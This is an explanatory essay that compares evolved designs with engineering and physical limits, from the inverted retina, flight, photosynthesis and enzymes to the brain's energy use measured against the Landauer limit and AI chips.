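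Another defence of the backwards retina is that it keeps the receptors close to their supply of food and oxygen. Directly behind the receptors is a layer of dark cells called the pigment epithelium, and behind that is the choroid, a sheet dense with blood vessels. *Antioxidants in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* explains that the outer retina, which contains the receptors, relies mainly on the choroid for its unusually large supply of oxygen. *Rod photoreceptors have a dual dependency on both aerobic glycolysis and OXPHOS* describes a model in which glucose passes from the choroid through the pigment epithelium to the receptors, which release lactate that the pigment cells burn as fuel. If the receptors turned round and nothing else changed, their light-sensitive ends would lose contact with the pigment cells. Moving the pigment cells and the choroid to the front would block the light.

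This is a good reason not to reverse the receptors of a present-day mouse, but a weaker reason to think the layout was originally the best one available. Receptors and pigment cells have had some 500 million years to become dependent on each other, just as Yudkowsky's genes A and B become inseparable. Octopuses also feed receptors that face the light.

### How birds feed the inner retina

The choroid does not supply the whole retina. In people, the nerve cells in front of the receptors have their own blood vessels, which cast shadows on the receptors. Birds have almost no vessels there, and Quanta Magazine's *How the Bird Eye Was Pushed to an Evolutionary Extreme* (2026) reports that biologists had long wondered how tissue that uses so much energy survived without blood vessels.

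In January 2026, Christian Damsgaard of Aarhus University and his colleagues reported in Nature that they had placed tiny oxygen sensors in the retinas of zebra finches, pigeons and chickens and found no oxygen in the inner part, about half of the tissue. The cells there break down glucose without oxygen, which yields two molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per molecule of glucose, compared with about 32 when oxygen is used. The inner retina takes up about 2.5 times as much glucose as other parts of the brain. A comb-shaped organ called the pecten delivers the glucose and removes the waste lactate. Anatomists had known about the pecten since the 17th century, and most had assumed that it delivered oxygen.

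Aarhus University's *Bird retinas function without oxygen* suggests that having no blood vessels in the retina sharpens a bird's vision, because vessels scatter light. Turtles and caimans have normal oxygen levels in their retinas, so Damsgaard's team thinks the ability to do without oxygen there evolved among the dinosaurs that led to birds. Gary Lewin, a physiologist in Berlin, warned against extending the result to every bird, because the team had tested no migratory species.

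The bird retina is highly refined, but the problem it solves is partly a result of its layout. If a bird's nerve cells lay behind its receptors, their blood vessels could lie there too, without blocking any light. According to *Saltatory axonal conduction in the avian retina*, the nerve fibres inside the retina also have to balance speed and energy use against transparency, which would hardly matter if the fibres ran behind the receptors.

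### Seeing a single photon

People who think evolved eyes are close to perfect often point out that humans can detect a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Experiments in the 1940s had shown only that people in complete darkness could report flashes of about five to seven photons. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. A camera detected one photon of the pair, and the other went towards the eye. Three young men sat in the dark, heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart, and said which sound had come with the photon.

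In 30,767 trials, the camera registered exactly one photon 2,420 times. The men chose correctly in 51.6% of these cases, whereas guessing would give 50%. The score could not have been much higher, because only about 20% of the partner photons reached the eye and about 30% of those would have triggered a receptor, so the retina produced a signal in about 6% of these cases. Someone who noticed every signal and guessed the rest of the time would score 6% plus half of 94%, or 53%.

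Guessing would produce a score of 51.6% or better about once in 18 experiments, so the main result is weak on its own. The men did better in the 242 trials where they felt most confident, getting 60% correct. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about once in a thousand experiments. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* reports that one of the two main pathways through the retina filters out almost all responses to single photons, which is a reason for caution.

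Even if people can see single photons, this is better evidence of how sensitive the receptors are than of which way they should face. It does suggest that the backwards layout wastes little light. About 70% of the photons that reach the eye trigger no receptor, but measurements that Franze and colleagues cite put the light scattered back by the retina at only 1–5%. They think total scattering is at least twice as large, but most of the extra light continues forwards and may still reach a receptor, although perhaps the wrong one. The layout's drawbacks are therefore mainly blur and the blind spot, which people rarely notice because each eye covers the other's.

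### A good layout or good repairs

These findings have led some writers to conclude that the inverted retina is a good design after all. Others think that selection has refined a poor layout it could not replace. The second view appears on the website vision-research.eu, which describes Müller cells as nature's solution to a problem that nature itself created 530 million years ago.

The human eye provides good evidence for the second reading. We see most sharply with the fovea, a small pit in the retina where the nerve layers lie to the side and leave the receptors uncovered. Its centre also has no retinal blood vessels. If the nerve layers improved the image, it would be strange for them to be missing where vision is sharpest. Müller cells may still help there, since *The anatomy of the foveola reinvestigated* describes some at the centre of the monkey fovea with the properties of optical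 fibres. But they can do so without the nerve layers.

Mice compensate for the backwards retina in a different way. Light has to cross the nuclei of their rods before it reaches the light-sensitive ends. *Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina and behavioral sensitivity* reports that the DNA in these nuclei is unusually arranged so that it scatters light forwards instead of sideways, which helps mice see contrast in dim light. A retina with the light-sensitive ends in front would not need this arrangement.

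The tapetum, the mirror that makes a cat's eyes shine at night, has evolved dozens of times among vertebrates. The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) argues that it compensates for the backwards retina. The tapetum is weaker evidence, because a mirror gives receptors a second chance to catch light, which would help an animal in the dark whichever way its receptors faced.

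In favour of the first reading, Labin and Ribak argue that the layout must be efficient because all vertebrates have it. But vertebrates inherited it from a common ancestor, so each species that has it counts as independent evidence only if some of them could have changed it. The argument from space is better. The layout may have suited the tiny eyes in which it began and later become a small handicap in large ones. For an eye as large as ours, the evidence fits a flawed layout with good repairs better than it fits a good layout, although the repairs work so well that a new layout might improve our sight only slightly.

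### What it takes to call a feature a flaw

Critics of the vertebrate retina have often judged it only by how well it passes light to the receptors. Before 2007, they could reasonably describe everything in front of the receptors as an obstacle, because nobody had shown that Müller cells guide light. A fair comparison with an eye whose receptors face the light also has to include the eye's size, its blood supply and the processing that the retina does before it sends signals to the brain. The octopus is an imperfect comparison because it does most of its visual processing behind the eye. The best test would compare two eyes of the same size, with the same nerve cells and energy supply, that differed only in which way the receptors faced.

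Critics also need to say which alternatives they are comparing the retina with. An engineer can consider any layout that physics allows, but a biologist who wants to know how well selection searches should consider only layouts that a population could have reached through working intermediates. Among these, the retina may be close to the best, a local optimum, even if an engineer could do better.

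The limit argument fails when it ignores this difference. In some 500 million years, vertebrates have not evolved a retina that faces the light. If every evolutionary path to one includes a stage of blindness, they would lack it whether it was better or worse than the one they have, so its absence would not show that it is no improvement.

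## Wings, leaves and enzymes against engineering and physical limits

Flight, energy capture and chemistry are fairer tests of natural selection against engineering than the retina is. People have built things that do the same jobs and can measure both on one scale, whereas nobody can compare our retina with an otherwise identical one that faces the light. Whether natural selection or engineering does better often depends on which measure is used.

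### Birds and aircraft

Aircraft fly much faster than birds and carry far more. Researchers have timed common swifts at about 110 km/h in level flight, and a peregrine falcon can exceed 300 km/h in a dive. An airliner cruises at about 900 km/h, and in 1976 the SR-71 spy plane flew at more than 3,500 km/h. A large eagle can lift a few kilograms, while a Boeing 747-400 freighter can carry more than 110 tonnes.

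The contest over energy is much closer. AI Impacts (2020), a group that studies the future of AI, estimated how much energy two animals and a range of aircraft need to move each kilogram of their total weight. Converted to kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre, some of its estimates are:

| Flyer | Energy (kJ per kg-km) |
|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 0.33–0.71 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1.2–2.6 |
| Airbus A320 | 1.6–3.0 |
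| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 2.2–5.3 |
| Monarch butterfly | 2.8–15 |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 16–45 |

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* originally concluded that the best animal was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine. In 2022 the group added the Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone that scored about 50 times better than the albatross, and reversed its conclusion. But the group did not count the sunlight the drone collects, or the energy the albatross and the butterfly take from the wind.

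A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A flyer's glide ratio, *L*, is the distance it can glide forward for each metre it sinks. In steady level flight in still air, it needs

9.8 / (*ηL*) kilojoules per kilogram-kilometre

where *η* is the share of its fuel energy that becomes useful thrust. A 747 has a glide ratio of about 17 and turns about 35% of its fuel energy into thrust, which gives 1.6 kJ, well within AI Impacts' range. An albatross has a glide ratio of about 20. If its muscles are 25% efficient, it should need about 2 kJ. To manage on 0.33 kJ without help from the wind, its muscles would have to be about 150% efficient. So the albatross and the airliner are roughly level in still air, although the airliner flies more than ten times as fast. The albatross's real advantage is its skill at extracting energy from the wind over the sea.

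Comparing distance flown per unit of energy instead would give the animals an enormous lead. On one kilojoule, about a quarter of a raspberry by the estimate in *flights of wonder*, a monarch butterfly flies at least 100 km and a 747 flies about two millimetres, mostly because the 747 weighs roughly half a billion times as much.

Birds are still better than machines at many other things. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania without landing, on stored fat. Small drones can hover and dodge branches, but most need a new battery within an hour. No machine can also perch in the rain, gather its own fuel, repair itself and reproduce, as birds do.

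### Leaves and solar panels

A typical new solar panel turns about 22% of the sunlight that hits it into electricity, while a crop stores about 1% of the sunlight that reaches its field over a year. The panel's figure is for bright light in a standard test and leaves out storing the electricity, whereas the crop's figure is for chemical energy that will keep for months and takes into account cloudy days, bare soil after the harvest and the energy used to grow the leaves.

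The comparison is fairer if the panel also makes a fuel, by using its electricity to split water into hydrogen. If this step is 70% efficient, the panel stores about 15% of the sunlight's energy. Heat, dirt and wiring losses might reduce that to 11 or 12%. Making the panel takes about as much energy as it produces in one or two years, and it lasts 25 years or more, so subtracting that energy changes little. The panel still stores about ten times as much as the crop.

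Part of the gap comes from the chemistry of photosynthesis. Only about half the energy in sunlight comes in colours that a leaf can use, and the leaf fails to absorb about a tenth of that. Turning one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar takes at least eight photons, and the sugar holds about 27% of their energy. That leaves about 12% of the energy in the original sunlight. In plants such as wheat, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide often captures oxygen instead, and correcting this uses about half of the remaining energy. The plant then burns roughly 30% of the rest to stay alive. More careful calculations give a maximum efficiency of 4.6% for wheat and 6% for maize, which concentrates carbon dioxide around the enzyme and so prevents most of the oxygen capture.

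Real crops fall well short even of these limits, but natural selection does not act to maximise energy per square metre. In full sun, many leaves absorb more light than they can use, and a plant loses hundreds of molecules of water for each molecule of carbon dioxide it takes in. A plant that is short of water or nitrogen gains little from capturing more light. It may gain more from growing a wasteful canopy that shades its neighbours. The 1% is therefore poor evidence of how well selection can refine a solar collector. The first step of photosynthesis is better evidence, because nearly every photon that a healthy leaf absorbs in dim light moves an electron.

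### Rotating parts

ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP in cells, is a motor that is also close to the physical limit. Protons flowing through a membrane turn a ring of proteins, which turns a shaft. With each turn, the shaft forces three other parts of the enzyme to make one molecule of ATP each.

In the late 1990s, Masasuke Yoshida, Kazuhiko Kinosita and their colleagues measured the half of ATP synthase that holds the shaft. They ran it in reverse, so that it consumed ATP, and attached a long glowing filament to the shaft to watch it turn under a microscope. The shaft turned in steps of a third of a turn, each using one molecule of ATP. From the drag of the water, they estimated a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres. Multiplying this by the angle of a step, 2π/3, gives about 84 piconewton-nanometres of work, roughly all the energy a molecule of ATP releases in a cell.

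Only this part of the process approaches 100% efficiency, and only when it runs slowly against a heavy load. If a cell makes 32 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose, and each mole of ATP stores about 50 kJ, the cell captures 1,600 of the 2,870 kJ available per mole of glucose, or 56%. The best gas-fired power stations exceed 60%, but they burn their fuel at temperatures that would destroy any cell.

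Rotating parts are rare in nature. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that freely rotating wheels had evolved only three times. Asked which three, he named ATP synthase and the bacterial flagellum, a spinning filament that drives bacteria through water, and said he had forgotten the third. One reader suggested the mantis shrimp, which can roll across a beach, but it rolls its whole body and has no axle. A plausible candidate is the swimming filament of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, which also spins but evolved separately. The exact count depends on which motors share an ancestor.

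All the clear cases of wheels in living things are microscopic. A wheel made of living tissue would need blood vessels and nerves, which would twist and break as it turned. A molecular rotor needs neither, because it has no cells to feed. It is also hard to see how a partly evolved axle would help an animal. The lack of wheeled animals therefore has little bearing on whether wheels are useful, although they would be less useful in a forest than on a road.

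### How fast enzymes could be

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Its turnover number, *k*cat, is how many molecules it converts per second when there are so many that adding more would not speed it up. When molecules are scarce, the number it converts per second is their concentration multiplied by its catalytic efficiency, *k*cat/*K*M, where *K*M is the concentration at which it works at half its top speed.

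Physics limits this efficiency because an enzyme cannot convert a molecule before the two have met. Diffusing molecules hit a target of radius *R* at a rate of 4π*DR* times their concentration, where *D* measures how fast they diffuse. Typical values for a small molecule and a protein give several billion collisions per second at one mole per litre. Most collisions miss the small pocket where the reaction happens, so the usual estimate of the diffusion limit is 10^8 to 10^9 per second at that concentration.

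Textbooks tend to feature the few enzymes that come close to the physical limit. *How far can you go?* (Kell and Roberts, 2026) lists five, including carbonic anhydrase, which handles carbon dioxide in the blood and has an efficiency of about 10^9. *The moderately efficient enzyme* (Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, 2011) collected published measurements for several thousand enzymes and found that the typical one has an efficiency of only about 10^5 and converts at most about 10 molecules per second. About 60% of the efficiencies lie between 10^3 and 10^6, according to BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes*. If each litre contained a millionth of a mole of the starting chemical, an enzyme with an efficiency of 10^9 would convert 1,000 molecules per second, while the typical enzyme would convert one every ten seconds.

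Kell and Roberts suggest that selection for faster enzymes has usually been weak. Suppose a cell makes a chemical in 20 steps, each with its own enzyme, and all the steps limit the output equally. In a simple model, doubling the speed of one enzyme raises the output by 2.6%, and making it infinitely fast raises the output by only 5.3%. The benefit to the organism is usually smaller still, and may be too small for selection to outweigh genetic drift.

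Another proposed explanation is that many enzymes are stuck at local optima. In one experiment, researchers tested nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. About 2.4% of the variants scored higher than the natural protein in the binding test, the best of them nearly nine times as high. None of the 15 best kept any of the four natural amino acids. This does not prove that selection failed, since the bacterium may have no use for stronger binding.

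Kell and Roberts believe that most enzymes could approach the diffusion limit, but they call this a prejudice and say the question is open. Some reactions may be harder to speed up than others. Still, the slowness of a typical enzyme is weak evidence of a physical limit, because under both of their explanations it would be slow even if much faster enzymes were possible.

### Enzymes that people have improved or designed

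Directed evolution is an evolutionary algorithm run on real molecules, in which chemists mutate the gene for an enzyme and test thousands of the variants. Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Protein engineering*, report that one company improved an enzyme for making the cholesterol drug atorvastatin 4,000-fold. Another group improved an enzyme for making an experimental drug more than 38,000-fold. Directed evolution has also produced enzymes for reactions unknown in nature, including some that build the three-carbon rings found in certain medicines.

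Such gains are large partly because the starting enzymes were bad at the new task. No organism had needed to make atorvastatin, and chemists often want enzymes to work in solvents and at concentrations never found in cells. The final enzymes are seldom fast compared with natural ones. Kell and Roberts note that a well-known enzyme for making the diabetes drug sitagliptin became many thousands of times better, yet converts only about 25 molecules per second. Chemists usually stop improving an enzyme once it is good enough for the factory, just as selection stops when an enzyme meets the cell's needs.

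A harder test is to design an enzyme on a computer without then evolving it in the laboratory. Researchers often try this with the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. Earlier computer designs had efficiencies between 1 and 420. In 2025, Listov, Vos and colleagues reported a design with an efficiency of 123,000 and a turnover number of 30 per second in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*. This enzyme is about as good as a typical natural one, but its efficiency is still roughly a thousandth of the diffusion limit or less.

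Listov and colleagues combined fragments of natural proteins into thousands of new frames, calculated how to place the reacting parts inside them, and tested 73 of the designs. Only three worked measurably, with efficiencies of 210 or less. They then redesigned the pocket of one by computer, and a version with seven changes reached 12,700. Replacing one more amino acid, which designers had long believed was important, raised the efficiency another tenfold. The final enzyme differed from any natural protein in more than 140 places. But its fragments and overall shape came from natural selection, so the result does not show that engineers can do without them.

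This method relied on physical calculations rather than AI, which can generate a protein's whole frame. *Protein design and RNA design* describes how Lauko and colleagues used the AI program RFdiffusion to build frames around the parts needed for a reaction. They used a second program, PLACER, to check that these parts would stay in position through each step. Listov and colleagues report that recent enzymes in AI-generated proteins had turnover numbers of only 0.03 to 0.7 per second. Some had efficiencies of 10^4 or more, but only because they bound their targets very tightly.

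Later in 2025, *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* reported that enzymes designed partly by AI for two kinds of reaction rivalled the activity of enzymes improved by laboratory evolution. Designers cannot yet do this for every reaction. The 2026 review *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* concludes that newly designed enzymes still tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and that design works best for reactions chemists already understand in detail.

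### The argument from birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to argue that engineers can match an animal's useful ability without replicating or understanding the animal. In the 19th century, a sceptic could have listed many unexplained abilities of birds, such as soaring for hours without flapping. Aeroplanes arrived anyway, at about the time engines first produced as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine produced about 9 kilowatts and weighed about 80 kg.

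Kokotajlo had guessed this before he hired an assistant to collect figures for early engines. The assistant could not find figures for many of them. Kokotajlo infers that the Wrights' insight and experiments determined who flew first but not in which decade. That may understate how hard steering was. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896, and the Wrights learned to control gliders before they built their engine. Still, learning to steer took them only a few years.

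He then applies the argument to minds. Suppose a very simple artificial brain would work as well as a human one if it were ten times as large. Selection would still have produced a compact, complicated brain, because an animal with a brain ten times larger would need far more food and might not survive birth. The complexity and efficiency of the human brain are therefore almost no evidence that AI is hard to build. A sceptic would also have to show that AI needs some particular feature of the brain, and that engineers will not find a way to provide it soon.

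Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like to know whether it was typical. Two other cases fit his argument. In 1954 Bell Laboratories demonstrated a silicon solar cell that was about 6% efficient, when biologists were still working out how plants make sugar. Factories began turning nitrogen from the air into fertiliser in 1913, using heat, high pressure and an iron catalyst. Bacteria do the same job at ordinary temperatures with an enzyme whose structure nobody knew until 1992.

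Designed enzymes fit Kokotajlo's argument less well. Researchers began designing Kemp elimination enzymes around 2008 and took some 17 years to match a typical natural enzyme, using fragments of natural proteins. A badly built enzyme has no equivalent of the powerful engine that can make up for a crude wing. According to Listov and colleagues, moving an enzyme's reacting parts by a few hundredths of a nanometre can make it orders of magnitude less efficient. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest where more of something readily available can make up for poor design. He thinks larger neural networks and longer training do this in AI.

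### Who chooses the measure

One can object that people chose the measures on which machines win. Every aircraft from the Wright Flyer onward would have failed if judged by whether it could land on a twig or reproduce. Self-repair and self-reproduction are hard engineering problems, and comparisons of fuel use or speed leave them out.

Counting the energy needed to build the machine would not reverse the result for aircraft. An empty 747 weighs about 180 tonnes. If making each kilogram took 1,000 megajoules, about five times what it takes to produce aluminium, building the aircraft would take 180 million megajoules. Over 100,000 hours of flying, it burns roughly a million tonnes of fuel, which contains more than 200 times that much energy. The comparison does leave out the 747's dependence on mines, factories and thousands of skilled people, none of which an albatross needs to feed itself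 or reproduce.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Engineers have solved the problem of carrying people through the air even though aircraft cannot reproduce, because passengers do not need them to. The inability to reproduce would be a serious flaw in a machine meant to maintain itself on a distant planet. The objection is stronger against the comparison with minds, because people value intelligence largely for its use in unforeseen situations, and a narrow measure could leave out the ability to handle them.

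### When engineers are likely to win

Engineers have done best where they wanted something that natural selection had not favored. Drug companies could make enzymes thousands of times better at the reactions they wanted because the enzymes had evolved for other reactions, and aircraft designers gained speed and payload by giving up birds' ability to perch and nest.

New materials help engineers too. Cells cannot purify silicon or cast the metal blades of a jet engine, and an animal could not survive the temperatures at which these materials work. Engineers also have an advantage where no series of small, useful steps leads to a design, as with a large wheel on an axle.

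Selection is much harder to beat where the task is old, proteins suit it well and small steps lead to improvement. Triose phosphate isomerase, which helps to break down sugar, works close to the diffusion limit and normally consists of two identical halves. Kell and Roberts report that chemists made a version with only one half, which was very slow. Directed evolution made it faster, but not as fast as the natural enzyme.

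## The brain's energy use against physical limits

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use. Some writers think this is close to the least power that physics would allow any computer to use for the same work. If they are right, engineers have little room to build a more energy-efficient mind. Others think the brain uses about a million times more energy than physics requires.

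### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Before the erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is certainly 0, so the computer has become more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings become more disorderly by at least as much, which takes heat of at least

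*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, describes the first experiment to measure heat this small. Physicists used a laser to make two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead, and tracked the bead as it moved between them.

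The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which pass signals to one another at 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses. If each neuron fires once a second on average, there are 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts among them gives 2 × 10^−14 to 2 × 10^−13 joules per event, or roughly 7 million to 70 million times the Landauer limit. This treats each event as the erasure of one bit. If an event is equivalent to 100 erasures, the brain's energy use is only 70,000 to 700,000 times the limit.

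In 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again (quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, 2023). He contrasted this with ATP synthase, which is nearly 100% efficient. ATP synthase is a bottleneck for all metabolism and is over 1.5 billion years old, so selection has had much longer to refine it than to refine large brains.

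Measurements on flies give a similar figure. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and his colleagues estimated that a synapse in a blowfly's retina uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP to transmit one bit. The energy in one molecule of ATP is about 28 times the Landauer limit, so the synapse uses about 280,000 times the limit per bit. Sending a bit by electrical signals within a cell took 100 to 1,000 times as much ATP as sending it across the synapse.

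### Cannell's case for a higher floor

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that no practical computer could work at the Landauer limit, and that the realistic minimum energy use is not far below the brain's. His argument has three parts, which concern reliability, precision and wiring.

A bit has to withstand the random motion of the atoms around it. In Cannell's model, a switch that uses energy *E* fails with a probability of about e^(−*E*/*kT*). At the Landauer limit this is one half, which is no better than chance. At 0.1 electronvolts (eV) the switch fails about 2% of the time, and at 1 eV, about 50 times the Landauer limit, it fails less than once in 10^16 operations.

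Cannell treats a synaptic event as a multiplication of the incoming signal by the synapse's strength. The synapse represents the result as a number of charged particles, which varies randomly. This variation grows with the square root of the number, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits of precision) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell assumes 100,000, at about 0.1 eV each, so one event uses 10,000 eV, half a million times the Landauer limit. Yudkowsky had given the same figure as a measure of the brain's inefficiency, but Cannell attributes it to the precision of the multiplication. At 10^14 to 10^15 events a second, synaptic events would use between 0.2 and 2 watts in total.

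Cannell then adds the energy used by wiring. The brain contains roughly a million kilometres of fibres, and he models each as a row of tiles about a nanometre long. Passing a bit from one tile to the next takes up to 1 eV. If each fibre carries 10 bits a second, signalling takes another watt or so. Cannell assumes that the brain uses 10 watts for computing, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

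Cannell was mainly interested in what happens after AI matches the brain. If the brain used a million times more energy than the practical minimum, he reasons, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades afterwards, and an AI that designed its own hardware might make those improvements much faster. If the brain is near the minimum, matching it will leave little room for further improvement. He still expects machines to match people, at first using about a kilowatt each.

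### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Jake Cannell's analysis but could not judge it himself. In April 2023 he posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, which attracted more than a hundred comments.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a contestant called DaemonicSigil disputed how much energy reliability and precision require. Storing a bit securely takes a high energy barrier, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy afterwards, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes. Precision doesn't require many particles either. A digital circuit could use as little as about 0.3 eV to multiply two 8-bit numbers, while DaemonicSigil estimates that Cannell's version would use about 6,000 eV.

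Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each signal after use. The physicist Michael Frank, whose work both sides had cited, confirmed in the discussion that he had been describing conventional machines too. He wrote that slowing the erasure of a bit can bring the energy used closer to Landauer's figure, but that the machinery controlling the erasure also uses energy, which most analyses leave out.

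In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes disputed the argument about wires. He points out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since all the data on Earth travels round the Sun every year using almost none. The voltage in a short wire on a chip also rises along its whole length at once, so the bit isn't copied from tile to tile.

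Byrnes attributes the high losses in real chips to a mismatch between switches and wires. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but less than one millivolt is enough to send a clear signal down a wire. Engineers use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so using 0.7 millivolts in the wires would cut the loss by a factor of about 500,000. That would require a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a new kind of switch. Byrnes thinks several such devices are possible in principle, but he does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

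Another contestant, spxtr, calculated the losses in a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. A one-watt signal could carry 160 billion bits a second and would lose about 0.9 watts to heat. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) per bit per millimetre, compared with 10 to 100 in Cannell's model for wires on a chip. Cannell answered that such a cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain. He came to regret calling his figure fundamental, but he still thought it significant that evolved and engineered wiring use similar amounts of energy despite being made of different materials.

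Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had pressed both sides to identify exactly where they disagreed. He judged entries by whether they added new technical arguments and described himself as a layman, so the awards do not settle the physics. But the contest left him much more sceptical of Cannell's view, which he had once supported in a talk. He thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid, although many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs still seemed sensible to him.

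Cannell's critics are right about the physics, but recovering the energy of signals may be impractical. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert reports that his fellow statistical physicists mostly regard logically reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, as a non-starter. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, also a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

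Cannell's energy floor also depends on the brain's design, because it assumes the brain's number of synapses, their precision and the amount of wiring. Someone who multiplies two four-digit numbers in a minute uses about 1,200 joules, while a chip needs a few trillionths of a joule. Each of the person's synapses may be working efficiently, but the brain multiplies numbers in a very indirect way. Cannell accepts this for arithmetic but argues that the brain is efficient at older tasks such as vision.

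### How the brain saves energy

Neuroscientists have found many signs that selection has economised on energy and wiring. In the 1990s, Christopher Cherniak studied the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose nervous system has 11 main clusters of neurons. The clusters could lie along the body in about 40 million orders, and he found that the actual order uses the least wiring.

This result does not hold for individual neurons. Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag reported in 2006 that rearranging the worm's neurons could shorten its wiring by 48%, and rearranging the areas of a macaque's cortex could save 32%. They suggest that brains have some long connections, despite the extra wiring, because these let signals reach their destination in fewer steps.

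The brain also saves energy by keeping most neurons quiet. Suppose that in each hundredth of a second a neuron either fires or stays silent, and that firing uses 100 times as much energy as silence. A neuron that fires half the time conveys the most information, one bit per hundredth of a second. But a neuron that fires about 3% of the time conveys 2.5 times as much information per unit of energy. Real neurons fire rarely. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the energy supply of the human cortex may allow fewer than 1% of its neurons to be highly active at once.

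Wolpert thinks the brain's heavy energy use is a reason to presume that selection has made it thermodynamically efficient. An animal that could think equally well on less food would have an advantage, and small changes to firing rates or fibre lengths could save energy step by step. But the result may be only a local optimum among brains that signal with ions and chemicals, and other designs might use far less energy.

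### How much computation the brain performs

The usual unit for comparing brains with chips is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does.

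- The mechanistic method estimates what it would take to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform the same tasks. If each of 10^15 synaptic events a second takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to model, the total is 10^15 to 10^17. Carlsmith finds a range of 10^13 to 10^17 plausible.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. Moravec reckoned that a computer needed about 10^9 operations a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as heavy, which gives 10^14. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the rest of the brain may not work like a retina.
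- The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit. Twenty watts could pay for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, so if every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second.
- The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, and less than 10% likely that the task needs more than 10^21. Both estimates assume the right software exists, and writing it may be very hard. They are estimates of what would be enough, so a more efficient program might need far less. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's limit to bound the brain's computation was like using the population of the world to bound the number of fraudulent votes in an American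 election, but he still found the bound useful for answering people who claim to have no idea how much the brain computes.

### Brains and AI chips

Nvidia's B200, which many AI data centres installed in 2025, can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP per second on roughly 1,000 watts, or about 4 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it uses 2 × 10^−14 joules for each, about 20 times less. Across Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the brain could be anywhere from 2,000 times more efficient than the chip to about four times less efficient.

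These figures don't include the energy used to fetch data. A chip has to fetch a neural network's weights from memory before using them, whereas the brain stores the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it. Cannell calculates that moving 10^15 bits three centimetres across a graphics chip takes about 3,000 joules, so updating a brain-sized network 100 times a second would need 300 kilowatts just to move the data. Companies reduce the energy used per conversation by fetching each weight once and using it for many conversations at the same time.

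Comparing whole tasks can give quite a different result. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If someone needs ten minutes to write a comparable answer, their brain uses 12,000 joules, about 14 times as much as the prompt, not counting the rest of the body. Harder tasks can reverse the comparison. If an AI system used 100 times as much energy on a problem as on the median prompt, the brain of a person who solved it in less than 72 minutes would use less.

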